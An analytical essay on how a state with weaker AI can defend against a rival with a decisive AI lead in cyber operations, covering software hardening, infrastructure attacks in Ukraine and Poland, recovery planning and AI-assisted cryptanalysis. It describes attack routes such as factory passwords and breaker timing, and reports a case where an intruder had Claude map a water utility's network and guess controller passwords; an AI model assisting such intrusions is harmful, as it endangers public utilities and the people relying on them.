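The developers of the most capable models have chosen which defenders may use them first. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which Steffenson describes as an emergency coalition of major technology and security firms. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. These arrangements give some defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. But when the likely attacker is the state where the developers are based, the arrangements help the attacker's side first.

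The rival then has only its own models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leader's models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

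AISI compared the open models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview's jump, and warned that open models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made an early check by testing Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the American models used about 20 to gain full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

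The lag may still be short in calendar time. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Zero Energy result in 2027. But a rival that waits for them gets a tool for finding flaws after the leader has had months to use a better one, and fixing those flaws won't undo any theft that has already happened.

A weaker model's lower price partly makes up for its lower quality. AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a rival could make about 70 runs with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. The extra runs would move the rival a long way down the table for flaws the weaker model can find, but would not help with the 50 flaws that the rival's models cannot find.

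The rival also benefits from repairs that others make. If Glasswing's members fix a browser used in both countries, the rival's officials can install the same update. A leader that wants to protect its own citizens therefore has to give up some of its ways into the rival's machines, unless it keeps certain flaws secret and leaves both sides exposed. If the rival moves to home-grown software, it no longer depends on a foreign supplier, but it loses these repairs. Its own models then have to find the flaws in code that the leader's companies have no reason to repair.

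### Defences that work without finding each flaw

A rival with weaker AI has good reason to prefer defences that work even if the leader finds flaws faster. One is to write software in a *memory-safe* language such as Rust, which stops a program from reading or writing computer memory it should not touch. These memory errors have long been a major source of serious flaws. Google reported in 2024 that they had fallen from 76 per cent of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, after its engineers moved new code to memory-safe languages.

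If 700 of the 1,000 flaws in the earlier example were memory errors, using a memory-safe language would remove all of them and leave 300. At the same search rates, the leader would know of 90 unrepaired flaws instead of 300, and the rival would not have had to find any of the 700. However, somebody has to rewrite or replace the old code, and a memory-safe language does not protect against a stolen password or a program that gives the wrong person permission.

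*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program exactly matches a precise specification of what it should do. Engineers write the specification and the proof, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small *kernel* (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse.

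The proof depends on stated assumptions. The original one assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates code into machine instructions), the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code all worked correctly. It also did not rule out timing leaks, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. An attacker with better AI would look for cases where these assumptions fail, or for something harmful that the specification allows.

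At the same effort per line, verifying a system of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, so full proofs currently suit small, critical components. AI could greatly reduce that work. This would especially help a state that is behind, because it can check a proof by computer without trusting whoever wrote it. A correct proof is just as good when a weaker AI produced it, since even the leader's AI cannot find a flaw that the proof has ruled out.

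Other defences are meant to limit the damage when the leader gets in somewhere. *Isolation* puts systems on separate networks or machines, and *minimal privileges* give each person and program only the access that a task requires. Steffenson argues for applying the same thinking to whole organisations, by identifying the functions that must not fail and redesigning systems so that a digital attack cannot cause the worst outcomes. He admits that the industries most exposed to sabotage also have the strongest commercial reasons to stay connected. He thinks the rising cost of monitoring and repair is making a one-off redesign look cheaper, though he gives no figures.

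Zero Energy shows how such measures can fail in practice. Its designers divided it into three parts, for corporate work, management and research, and gave its administrators a separate, protected workstation. Specialists helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security, but one misconfigured router still let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test attacks from outside and inside separately. Until then, the result is little evidence of how well isolation holds when it works as intended, but it suggests that states should not count on isolating their networks correctly at the first attempt.

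Whether a rival can protect information by keeping it offline depends on how it uses the information. It can keep weapon designs on machines with no outside connection, though this makes them less convenient to use, and the leader would then need a human agent or a corrupted device to reach them. A foreign ministry can't disconnect because it has to exchange messages with the outside world every day. But it can divide its files among, say, 20 equal compartments with separate access, so that a breach of one exposes only a twentieth of the archive, provided no administrator's account opens them all.

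Hidden access is the easiest of the leader's gains to deny, because the intruder has to stay unnoticed while the rival keeps disrupting that access. If the rival rebuilds its important machines from clean copies every month, the intruder has to break in again twelve times a year. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught each time, the intruder would have about a 28 per cent chance of going undetected all year. A single quick theft from a connected system is much harder to prevent. If the leader is much better at finding flaws, the rival should probably expect to lose whatever it keeps on such a system.

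## Disabling a rival's power, water and transport in a first strike

A *strategic cyber first strike* disables many of a state's essential systems at once, such as its power grid, waterworks and railways, to paralyse or threaten the state. The leader might launch the strike in the opening hour of a war, when the rival's army most needs electricity and trains. Or it might only demonstrate that it could launch one, and demand concessions. Both uses start with hidden access to the rival's networks, but the leader must then make physical equipment fail when it chooses and keep it out of action long enough to matter.

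Bahrami and colleagues define a "strategic cyber weapon" as a capability whose effects are lasting and reliable enough to change a government's decisions, and they conclude that no cyber capability has yet done this on its own. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Cyberattacks have helped more when the attacker was much stronger. In January 2026, for example, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived for an operation against the Venezuelan president. A decisive AI lead could create a similar mismatch between two states with comparable armies, so Ukraine's recovery is limited evidence that a rival far behind in AI would also recover.

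### Why many targets are harder than one

The computers and controllers that run physical processes, known as *operational technology*, differ from site to site. An attack written for one maker's controller may do nothing to another's. Many machines also have safeguards that involve no software, such as a relief valve that a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high. The attacker can rarely rehearse on the real target, so the effect is uncertain. A routine change of settings can also cut off access that took months to gain. If the attack works, staff can often go to the site and operate the equipment by hand.

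These difficulties compound when several attacks must work at the same time. Suppose that the leader needs to black out ten substations in the same hour, and that each attack has an independent 70 per cent chance of working. All ten will work less than 3 per cent of the time. If better AI raises each attack's chance to 95 per cent, all ten will work about 60 per cent of the time. The leader could also prepare attacks on 15 substations, any ten of which would be enough. It would then succeed about 72 per cent of the time, even if each attack still had only a 70 per cent chance. Preparing the extra attacks is slow work for human hackers but could take AI agents little effort.

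Agents could also read the manuals for hundreds of controllers, write a version of the attack for each, and keep checking that every route in still works. Bahrami and colleagues expect this to weaken what the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma, in which hackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. They point to two attacks on Iran's petrol stations, which they attribute to Israel. The first, in October 2021, disabled about 80 per cent of more than 4,300 stations. The second, in December 2023, disabled about 70 per cent, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. Bahrami and colleagues, most of whom work for companies that sell security products, infer that AI helps Israel keep such access open. AI offers much less help against mechanical safeguards such as spring-loaded valves, or against crews who drive out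 to make repairs.

### What attackers have achieved so far

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, 2016) reconstructs the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by hackers. On 23 December 2015 the attackers, who had been inside the networks of three regional power companies for months, took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The attackers also ruined the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Even after power returned, the companies worked without their full control systems for months.

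In December 2016 a program called Industroyer opened the breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv by sending the same kind of commands as the station's own control system. Part of the capital lost power for about an hour, until staff restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. If they had succeeded, engineers hurrying to switch the lines back on might have damaged the equipment. The attempt failed because of mistakes in the code that a capable AI might well have caught.

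In a joint advisory of February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies attributed the group to the Chinese state, which denies involvement, and judged that it was preparing to reach operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis. The hackers have caused no blackout, so defenders had to remove them but did not have to restore service. The case is good evidence that a state can keep access for years, but it does not show whether the hackers could have turned that access into lasting damage.

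An attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 came closer to a strike on many targets at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, during a spell of snowstorms. The hackers wrecked the controllers that grid operators use to supervise the farms remotely. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. At the heating plant, after months of spying and theft, the hackers tried to run a program that destroys files, but security software blocked it.

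Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing one. CERT Polska says the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but cites analyses that found losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid at the time. A grid with many small generators can lose some of them safely. The attackers would have needed to disable more sites, or larger ones, to cause a national blackout.

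The attackers stopped the machinery at a second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm's firewall, through a private mobile network that energy sites shared, to a controller that still had its factory password. They explored the plant's network for a week. At about 7 a.m. on the day of the attack, they shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system and set new passwords to lock the staff out. About half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, the staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity. The staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, so if the attackers had meant the shutdown as a threat, the staff would not have recognised it as one at first.

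AI can already help an intruder find a route to a utility's industrial equipment and try to break in. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude explore it. Within hours, Claude identified a server that connected the office to the industrial equipment, although the intruder had shown no prior interest in such equipment. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, Dragos found no sign that the intruder got any further, and the water service was not interrupted.

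Claude also wrote and kept improving a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules, but Dragos saw no new technique for attacking industrial systems in it. The AI saved the intruder time and supplied knowledge the intruder lacked. Dragos sells industrial security and so has a reason to overstate the threat, but it said it had not observed AI-driven attacks that could disrupt infrastructure by themselves. The case dates from before Mythos Preview and Astra, and much stronger models might not have needed to guess the password.

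### Why operators leave flaws open

An office computer can install an update overnight, but a controller in a power station may have to run continuously for a year or more, so its owner may wait for a planned shutdown before changing the software. Engineers then have to check that the turbine it controls still behaves safely. The equipment often stays in service for 15 to 30 years, sometimes after its maker has stopped supporting it. Many substations also have no staff on site. Some weaknesses have no patch. For example, Modbus, an old but common industrial protocol, lets devices accept commands without checking who sent them.

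The Polish farms had several of these problems at once. Most used Hitachi controllers, and the attackers loaded corrupted software onto them. Hitachi had added a digital signature check in a newer version, but owners had to switch it on, and CERT Polska found that none had. Even with the check on, the attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a version later than any at the affected sites. Many other devices had default passwords, so the attackers could log in without exploiting a flaw.

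A rival should change its passwords, which is easy, but that would not keep out a leader whose AI finds new flaws every week. A plant that installs updates only during a yearly shutdown is exposed, just before each one, to every flaw the leader has found in the past year. More frequent shutdowns would shorten that period but cause more interruptions, which would do some of the harm the attacker intends. Operators therefore need a way to stay safe while the leader is operating their controllers.

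### Putting the worst outcomes beyond digital reach

The redesign that Steffenson recommends follows a method from Idaho National Laboratory called *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*. Engineers first choose the functions that must not fail. They then trace how the organisation delivers each function, including the suppliers and remote connections it relies on, and plan an attack on that function as an enemy would. Finally, they change the physical design so that no digital command can produce the worst outcome.

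The laboratory demonstrated the underlying danger in its 2007 Aurora test, when researchers wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. Each command was one that a breaker is supposed to obey. The timing did the damage, so an engineer who looked only for faulty software would have missed the cause.

A small waterworks, with invented figures, illustrates the method. It treats 10 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 20 kilograms a day. The engineers decide that the worst outcome is a harmful overdose. They trace the chlorine from its tank through a dosing pump to the water main. They also trace the pump's commands back through a controller to an operator's screen and a supplier's remote link. They find that the pump is far larger than the plant needs. At full speed it would add 20 milligrams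 per litre, and anyone who took over the controller could run it at that speed.

The engineers replace it with a pump that can physically deliver at most 40 kilograms of chlorine a day. The highest dose at normal flow is now 4 milligrams per litre, the American limit for drinking water. An attacker who understood the plant might slow the water instead, since at a quarter of the normal flow the same pump would add 16 milligrams per litre. To prevent this, the engineers wire a mechanical flow switch into the pump's power supply, so that the pump stops when the flow drops too low, without relying on a computer that could be attacked.

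The attacker can still turn the pump off. Staff then have to detect the problem with a test kit that doesn't rely on the plant's own sensors, and add chlorine by hand while people use stored water. With the new design, an attack that could have poisoned people instead causes an interruption they can manage. However, the smaller pump cannot raise the dose far when a flood muddies the river, so the staff might keep a second pump for such days, disconnected until somebody bolts it in place.

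Limits on individual machines give less protection to a whole grid. An attacker could disconnect thousands of generators or switch on millions of appliances at once without pushing any of them outside its safe range. Protective relays would probably save much of the equipment by disconnecting it, but this could spread the blackout. To limit that kind of damage, the rival has to be good at restoring power.

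### Restoring service by hand and from nothing

Ukraine restored power in 2015 by operating substations manually, which requires crews who know how to do it. A company that has automated its substations and let those crews go may have no one to send. Operators also need clean copies of every controller's program, stored where an attacker cannot reach them. The second Polish plant reloaded its controllers from clean copies. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid in December* lists eight official principles for connecting operational technology, one of which is to prepare an isolation plan. With such a plan, a plant can cut its outside connections during an attack and keep running.

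Large transformers are the hardest equipment to replace. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that buyers waited between 80 and 210 weeks for one. Spares are expensive, but without them the wait could be four years. In 2014 the Department of Energy put the price of a large transformer at roughly $2 million to $7.5 million, before transport and installation. In a 2012 trial, an American team moved three specially designed spares by road from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than six days. But ordinary units can weigh hundreds of tonnes and are often built to fit only one site.

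If a whole grid goes down, operators must perform a *black start*. Most large power stations need outside electricity to run the pumps and fans that start them. Operators therefore begin with a few plants that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. These plants send power along a chosen line to start a larger station. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would shut the restored section down again. Later, they join the restored sections together.

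Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in a blackout that was not caused by a cyberattack, and they re-energised their transmission networks within about 16 hours, with help from France and Morocco. An attacker could make recovery far slower by corrupting the control systems and blacking out neighbouring countries as well. In Great Britain, a standard due to take effect at the end of 2026 will require the grid operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

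A recovery plan that nobody has practised may fail for simple reasons, such as a flat battery or a radio that needs mains power. In 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA had utility crews restart a small, isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. Such exercises are more useful than rehearsing recovery from a storm, because they prepare crews for an attacker who tries to undo their repairs.

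A leader with AI could keep attacking for weeks. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, and fear that AI attacks could outpace repairs and so make reversible damage permanent in practice. The table makes this comparison for a simple case in which the leader disables a fixed number of new sites each day and the rival has enough crews to start on every repair at once.

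| Time to repair each site | Sites out after 30 days, at 10 attacks a day | Sites out after 30 days, at 100 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 or 3 | 25 |
| 3 days | 30 | 300 |
| 2 years | 300 | 3,000 |

Cutting the repair time from three days to six hours more than makes up for a tenfold increase in attacks. Mechanical limits and relays are meant to rule out the two-year row by ensuring that equipment survives an attack and can be switched back on. The rival could still have too few repair crews. If they can restore only 40 sites a day and the leader disables 100, the backlog grows by 60 a day however quick each repair is. The crews must also close the route that the attacker used, or the same site will soon be disabled again.

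### What the United States has done since June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with finding and repairing flaws. It gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws and to issue directives that would, among other things, help local utilities and rural hospitals obtain defensive tools, including frontier AI models where appropriate. It also provided for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Thirty days' early access is useful for protecting an office network, but a power station that updates its controllers once a year could easily miss the whole period.

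The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline for forming it. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI has found, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers and operators. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but mostly cannot order companies to make them, and that the government had not yet named an agency to run it from day to day. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* later described joint management by the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Repairing operational technology quickly is difficult, but Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that the industry must be able to make repairs as fast as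 AI finds the flaws.

Other American programmes deal more directly with equipment and recovery. An August 2026 order covers foreign hardware, software and remote-access services in the power grid, and could force operators to isolate or replace equipment already in use (DiMolfetta, *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid*, 2026). Project Armor, a Department of Energy effort to harden critical energy sites, will take five years (MeriTalk, *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*, 2026). CISA published a strategy in October for modernising operational technology and keeping essential functions running. The agency has 180 days, until spring 2027, to submit a plan for carrying it out (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical*, 2026).

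Hiring has moved faster. By late November CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The same announcement promoted CI Fortify, a CISA programme to help operators maintain services through major disruptions. The hiring figures don't show how many waterworks can run by hand or how many substations have access to a spare transformer. The June order sets aside no money, so it depends on what Congress provides.

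The limited evidence available suggests that coverage would start low. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic legal requirements on risk assessment and emergency planning, and that some still used default passwords. Many American utilities would therefore have to finish the cheap measures before they could begin redesigning pumps. If the United States were the rival rather than the leader, a five-year programme might also be too slow, because AISI has found that AI's cyber skills are growing quickly.

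### How much of the threat remains

A state that can't keep the leader out of its networks can still greatly reduce the damage from a strike. In the earlier formula for threats, network security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while mechanical limits and fast recovery lower the loss if it does. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of success and the rival expects a successful attack to cause a loss of 100, the leader can extract concessions worth up to 90. If the rival can restore most services within days, reducing the loss to 10, the leader can extract no more than 9.

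Denial on this scale looks achievable with existing technology, even for a defender with weaker AI, because a relief valve works equally well whatever model the attacker uses. But it would take years of engineering at a great many sites, and there is no recorded test against an attacker with a decisive lead. A two-day blackout would also kill people, particularly in winter.

Restoring services quickly helps a rival least when the leader needs only a short interruption. The power cut in Caracas was brief, and American forces needed it only while they were arriving. If a rival can restart its whole grid in a day, a threat to black out its cities loses most of its value, but its air-defence radars still need their own generators for the first hour.

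## Reading a rival state's encrypted communications

A leader that could read a rival's encrypted messages would know the rival's negotiating position before talks began and its army's orders before the army moved. The leader could collect the messages without breaking into the rival's machines, because radio signals cross borders and much internet traffic passes through other countries' cables. The rival has to assume the leader can record nearly everything it sends, and rely on encryption to make the recordings useless. A broken cipher is also more serious than a flaw in one company's software. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a study of how well AI can break ciphers, points out that a single break undoes every system built on the cipher at once and may expose messages sent years earlier.

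### Three kinds of security

No level of intelligence is enough to break the *one-time pad*. The sender adds a random key to the message letter by letter, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, and the recipient subtracts the same key. Suppose the leader intercepts XQBMWL. If the key was XXIMUB, the message was ATTACK. If the key was GMIEFH, the message was RETIRE. Every six-letter message has exactly one key that would produce this intercept, and all keys are equally likely, so the leader learns nothing from the intercept about which of these messages was sent.

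In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon called this perfect secrecy and defined it as

P(M | C) = P(M)

where M is the message and C the intercepted text. In other words, seeing the intercept does not change the probability of any message. Shannon proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the key has to be as long as the message. It must also be random and secret, and the two sides must never use it twice. In the early 1940s Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages of pad, and American codebreakers in the project known as Venona eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

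Most encryption uses much shorter keys. With a *symmetric cipher*, both sides share one key, typically 128 or 256 bits long, and use it for many messages. The standard one is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. An attacker can try every key until one turns the intercept into sensible text, so the cipher's security depends on how much computation that search takes. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹³ years, hundreds of times the age of the universe. If the leader's AI designed computers a million times faster, the search would still take about ten million years.

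A quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems in far fewer steps, could search the same keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps. But a single machine would have to perform those steps one after another, which would take almost 600,000 years at a million steps a second. The main danger to AES is a mathematical shortcut that avoids the search. Experts have looked for one for more than 25 years without finding it, but nobody has proved that none exists.

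*Public-key* schemes, which need no key shared in advance, depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and apparently hard to solve. In RSA, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. Factoring a small product such as 3,233 (53 × 61) is easy, but the best known methods would need many trillions of years to factor the 617-digit products used in RSA-2048, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Elliptic-curve schemes use a different problem of the same kind. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard for ordinary computers, and the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve both quickly.

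A web browser normally uses a public-key scheme to agree on a fresh AES key, then uses AES to encrypt everything after that. An attacker who breaks the public-key scheme learns the AES key and can read the traffic, however strong AES is.

### What a superhuman mathematician could change

A good enough mathematician may discover that a problem everyone thought was hard is actually easy, but cannot make a hard problem easy. The most general form of the question of whether such problems are easy is *P* versus *NP*. *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. *NP* contains the problems whose answers a computer can check that quickly. Finding a cipher key belongs to *NP*, because anyone with a message and its encrypted form can quickly test a proposed key.

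If P equals NP, and the method for solving NP problems is fast enough to use, no cipher with a short key is safe. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but that alone would not make ciphers safe. A problem can be hard in a few contrived cases and easy in ordinary ones, but a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, describes five possible worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians have proved.

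| World | What is true there | What a rival could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Problems with easily checked answers are easy to solve | One-time pads |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but typical cases are easy | One-time pads |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but nobody can create a hard problem together with its answer | One-time pads |
| Minicrypt | Some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible | Symmetric ciphers, with keys delivered in advance |
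| Cryptomania | Secure public-key encryption is possible | All three kinds, with well-chosen schemes |

Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. Cryptographers mostly work as if it were Cryptomania, but even there a particular scheme can be weak. Factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ, so the leader's AI might break RSA but not AES. That would hurt banks and online shops more than an army that can hand out keys before its units leave base. An algorithm the AI discovers might also be too slow to use, since in theory a problem counts as easy even if the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the hundredth power of its size.

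AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made such discoveries more plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) lists model-assisted proofs announced by OpenAI and Anthropic. They concern the Riemann hypothesis (about how prime numbers are spread), the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to the article, nobody has yet verified them. Even if all three are correct, they do not break a cipher or settle P versus NP.

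Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, told The Times that breaking public-key cryptography was probably no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, as Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* reports. His comparison assumes that a break exists, but if factoring is truly hard, no AI will find a fast way to do it.

### Sudden failures and false alarms

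A public-key scheme can look sound for years and then fail within days. SIKE, which used maps between elliptic curves, was meant to resist quantum computers. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept it as one of four candidates for further study. Later that month the researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. No one had solved the underlying problem in 11 years of attempts. Their attack relied on a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew. An AI that has read both cryptography and the relevant mathematics is well placed to find more such connections.

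Some claimed advances against encryption turn out to be wrong. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The main replacements for RSA rely on these problems being hard. Two other researchers independently found an error in the algorithm, and eight days after publication Chen acknowledged that he could not fix it. A state that abandoned a cipher after every such claim would spend a great deal and might switch to a worse one.

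### What AI has broken so far

AI has not publicly broken any widely used cipher at full strength, but it has improved quickly. In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) stated that language models could find mistakes in cryptographic code but could not attack the underlying mathematics. Four months later, language models were attacking the mathematics as well.

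*CryptanalysisBench* gave five models 191 tasks, mostly on schemes from NIST competitions. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) summarises the results. The models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes that people had already broken, which is weak evidence of originality because the attacks may have been in their training data. More impressively, each model broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which nobody had known a practical attack. These were mostly competition entries, and may have been unbroken only because few people had tried to break them.

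Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two stronger results from the company's Mythos Preview model. One is an attack on HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message but do not hide its contents. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK much easier to attack, and Mythos Preview found one. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a test target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions intended for use remained impractical to break, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

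In the second result, Mythos Preview attacked a research version of AES-128 that scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. The attack does not affect full AES. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) describes how the model improved the best earlier "meet-in-the-middle" attack, which saves work by storing and reusing intermediate calculations.

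On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a more far-reaching result about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the grid point nearest to a given position is apparently very hard. *Structured* lattices repeat a pattern, which makes keys smaller but gives an attacker something to exploit. Anthropic's quantum algorithm solves certain structured problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already warned in June about relying on such structure, noting that a fast quantum attack breaks a well-known encryption system from 2009 when that system uses the standard pattern.

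The result does not threaten messages today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm is far slower than older attacks at the key sizes people use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. A computer has checked the proofs, but only AI models have checked that the statements it verified match those in the papers. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not by enough to matter in practice.

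Other discoveries may be secret. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something separate from the lattice papers and advised people to treat RSA and elliptic curves as affected (IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*). On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called AI companies' discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* for both). The joint statement also said that the findings "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (The Journal's *'Do not ignore this'*, 2026).

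No one has published an attack on RSA-2048, and the warnings would make sense as a precaution even if no attack exists. But they show how little a rival can learn from published research about whether its ciphers are secure. A state that could read its rival's messages would want to keep that secret so that the rival kept sending them. The rival therefore has to change its ciphers before it has evidence that they have failed.

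### Replacing ciphers in time

In 2024 NIST published its first *post-quantum* standards, which should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA signs messages. Both depend on structured lattices. A third standard, SLH-DSA, also signs messages but relies only on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint and are hard to reverse. It could therefore remain secure even if public-key encryption were impossible, as it would be in Minicrypt. In 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

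A *hybrid* scheme avoids depending on a single mathematical problem. It runs two key exchanges side by side, such as ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange, and mixes the resulting keys into one, so an attacker has to break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they paired it with an elliptic-curve scheme, which still protected that traffic from ordinary computers after SIKE failed.

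If each of the two combined schemes has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is 1 per cent. But an AI able to break one may well be able to break the other, so against a decisive AI lead the chance of both failing could be much closer to 10 per cent. A leader with a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme anyway. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, choosing the highest practical security level and designing systems so that operators can replace a cipher quickly.

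Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, reported that over 35 per cent of human web traffic to Cloudflare used it. By December 2026 the figure was 73 per cent, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Setting up a key with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, takes 2,272 bytes instead of 64, which a modern browser can easily handle.

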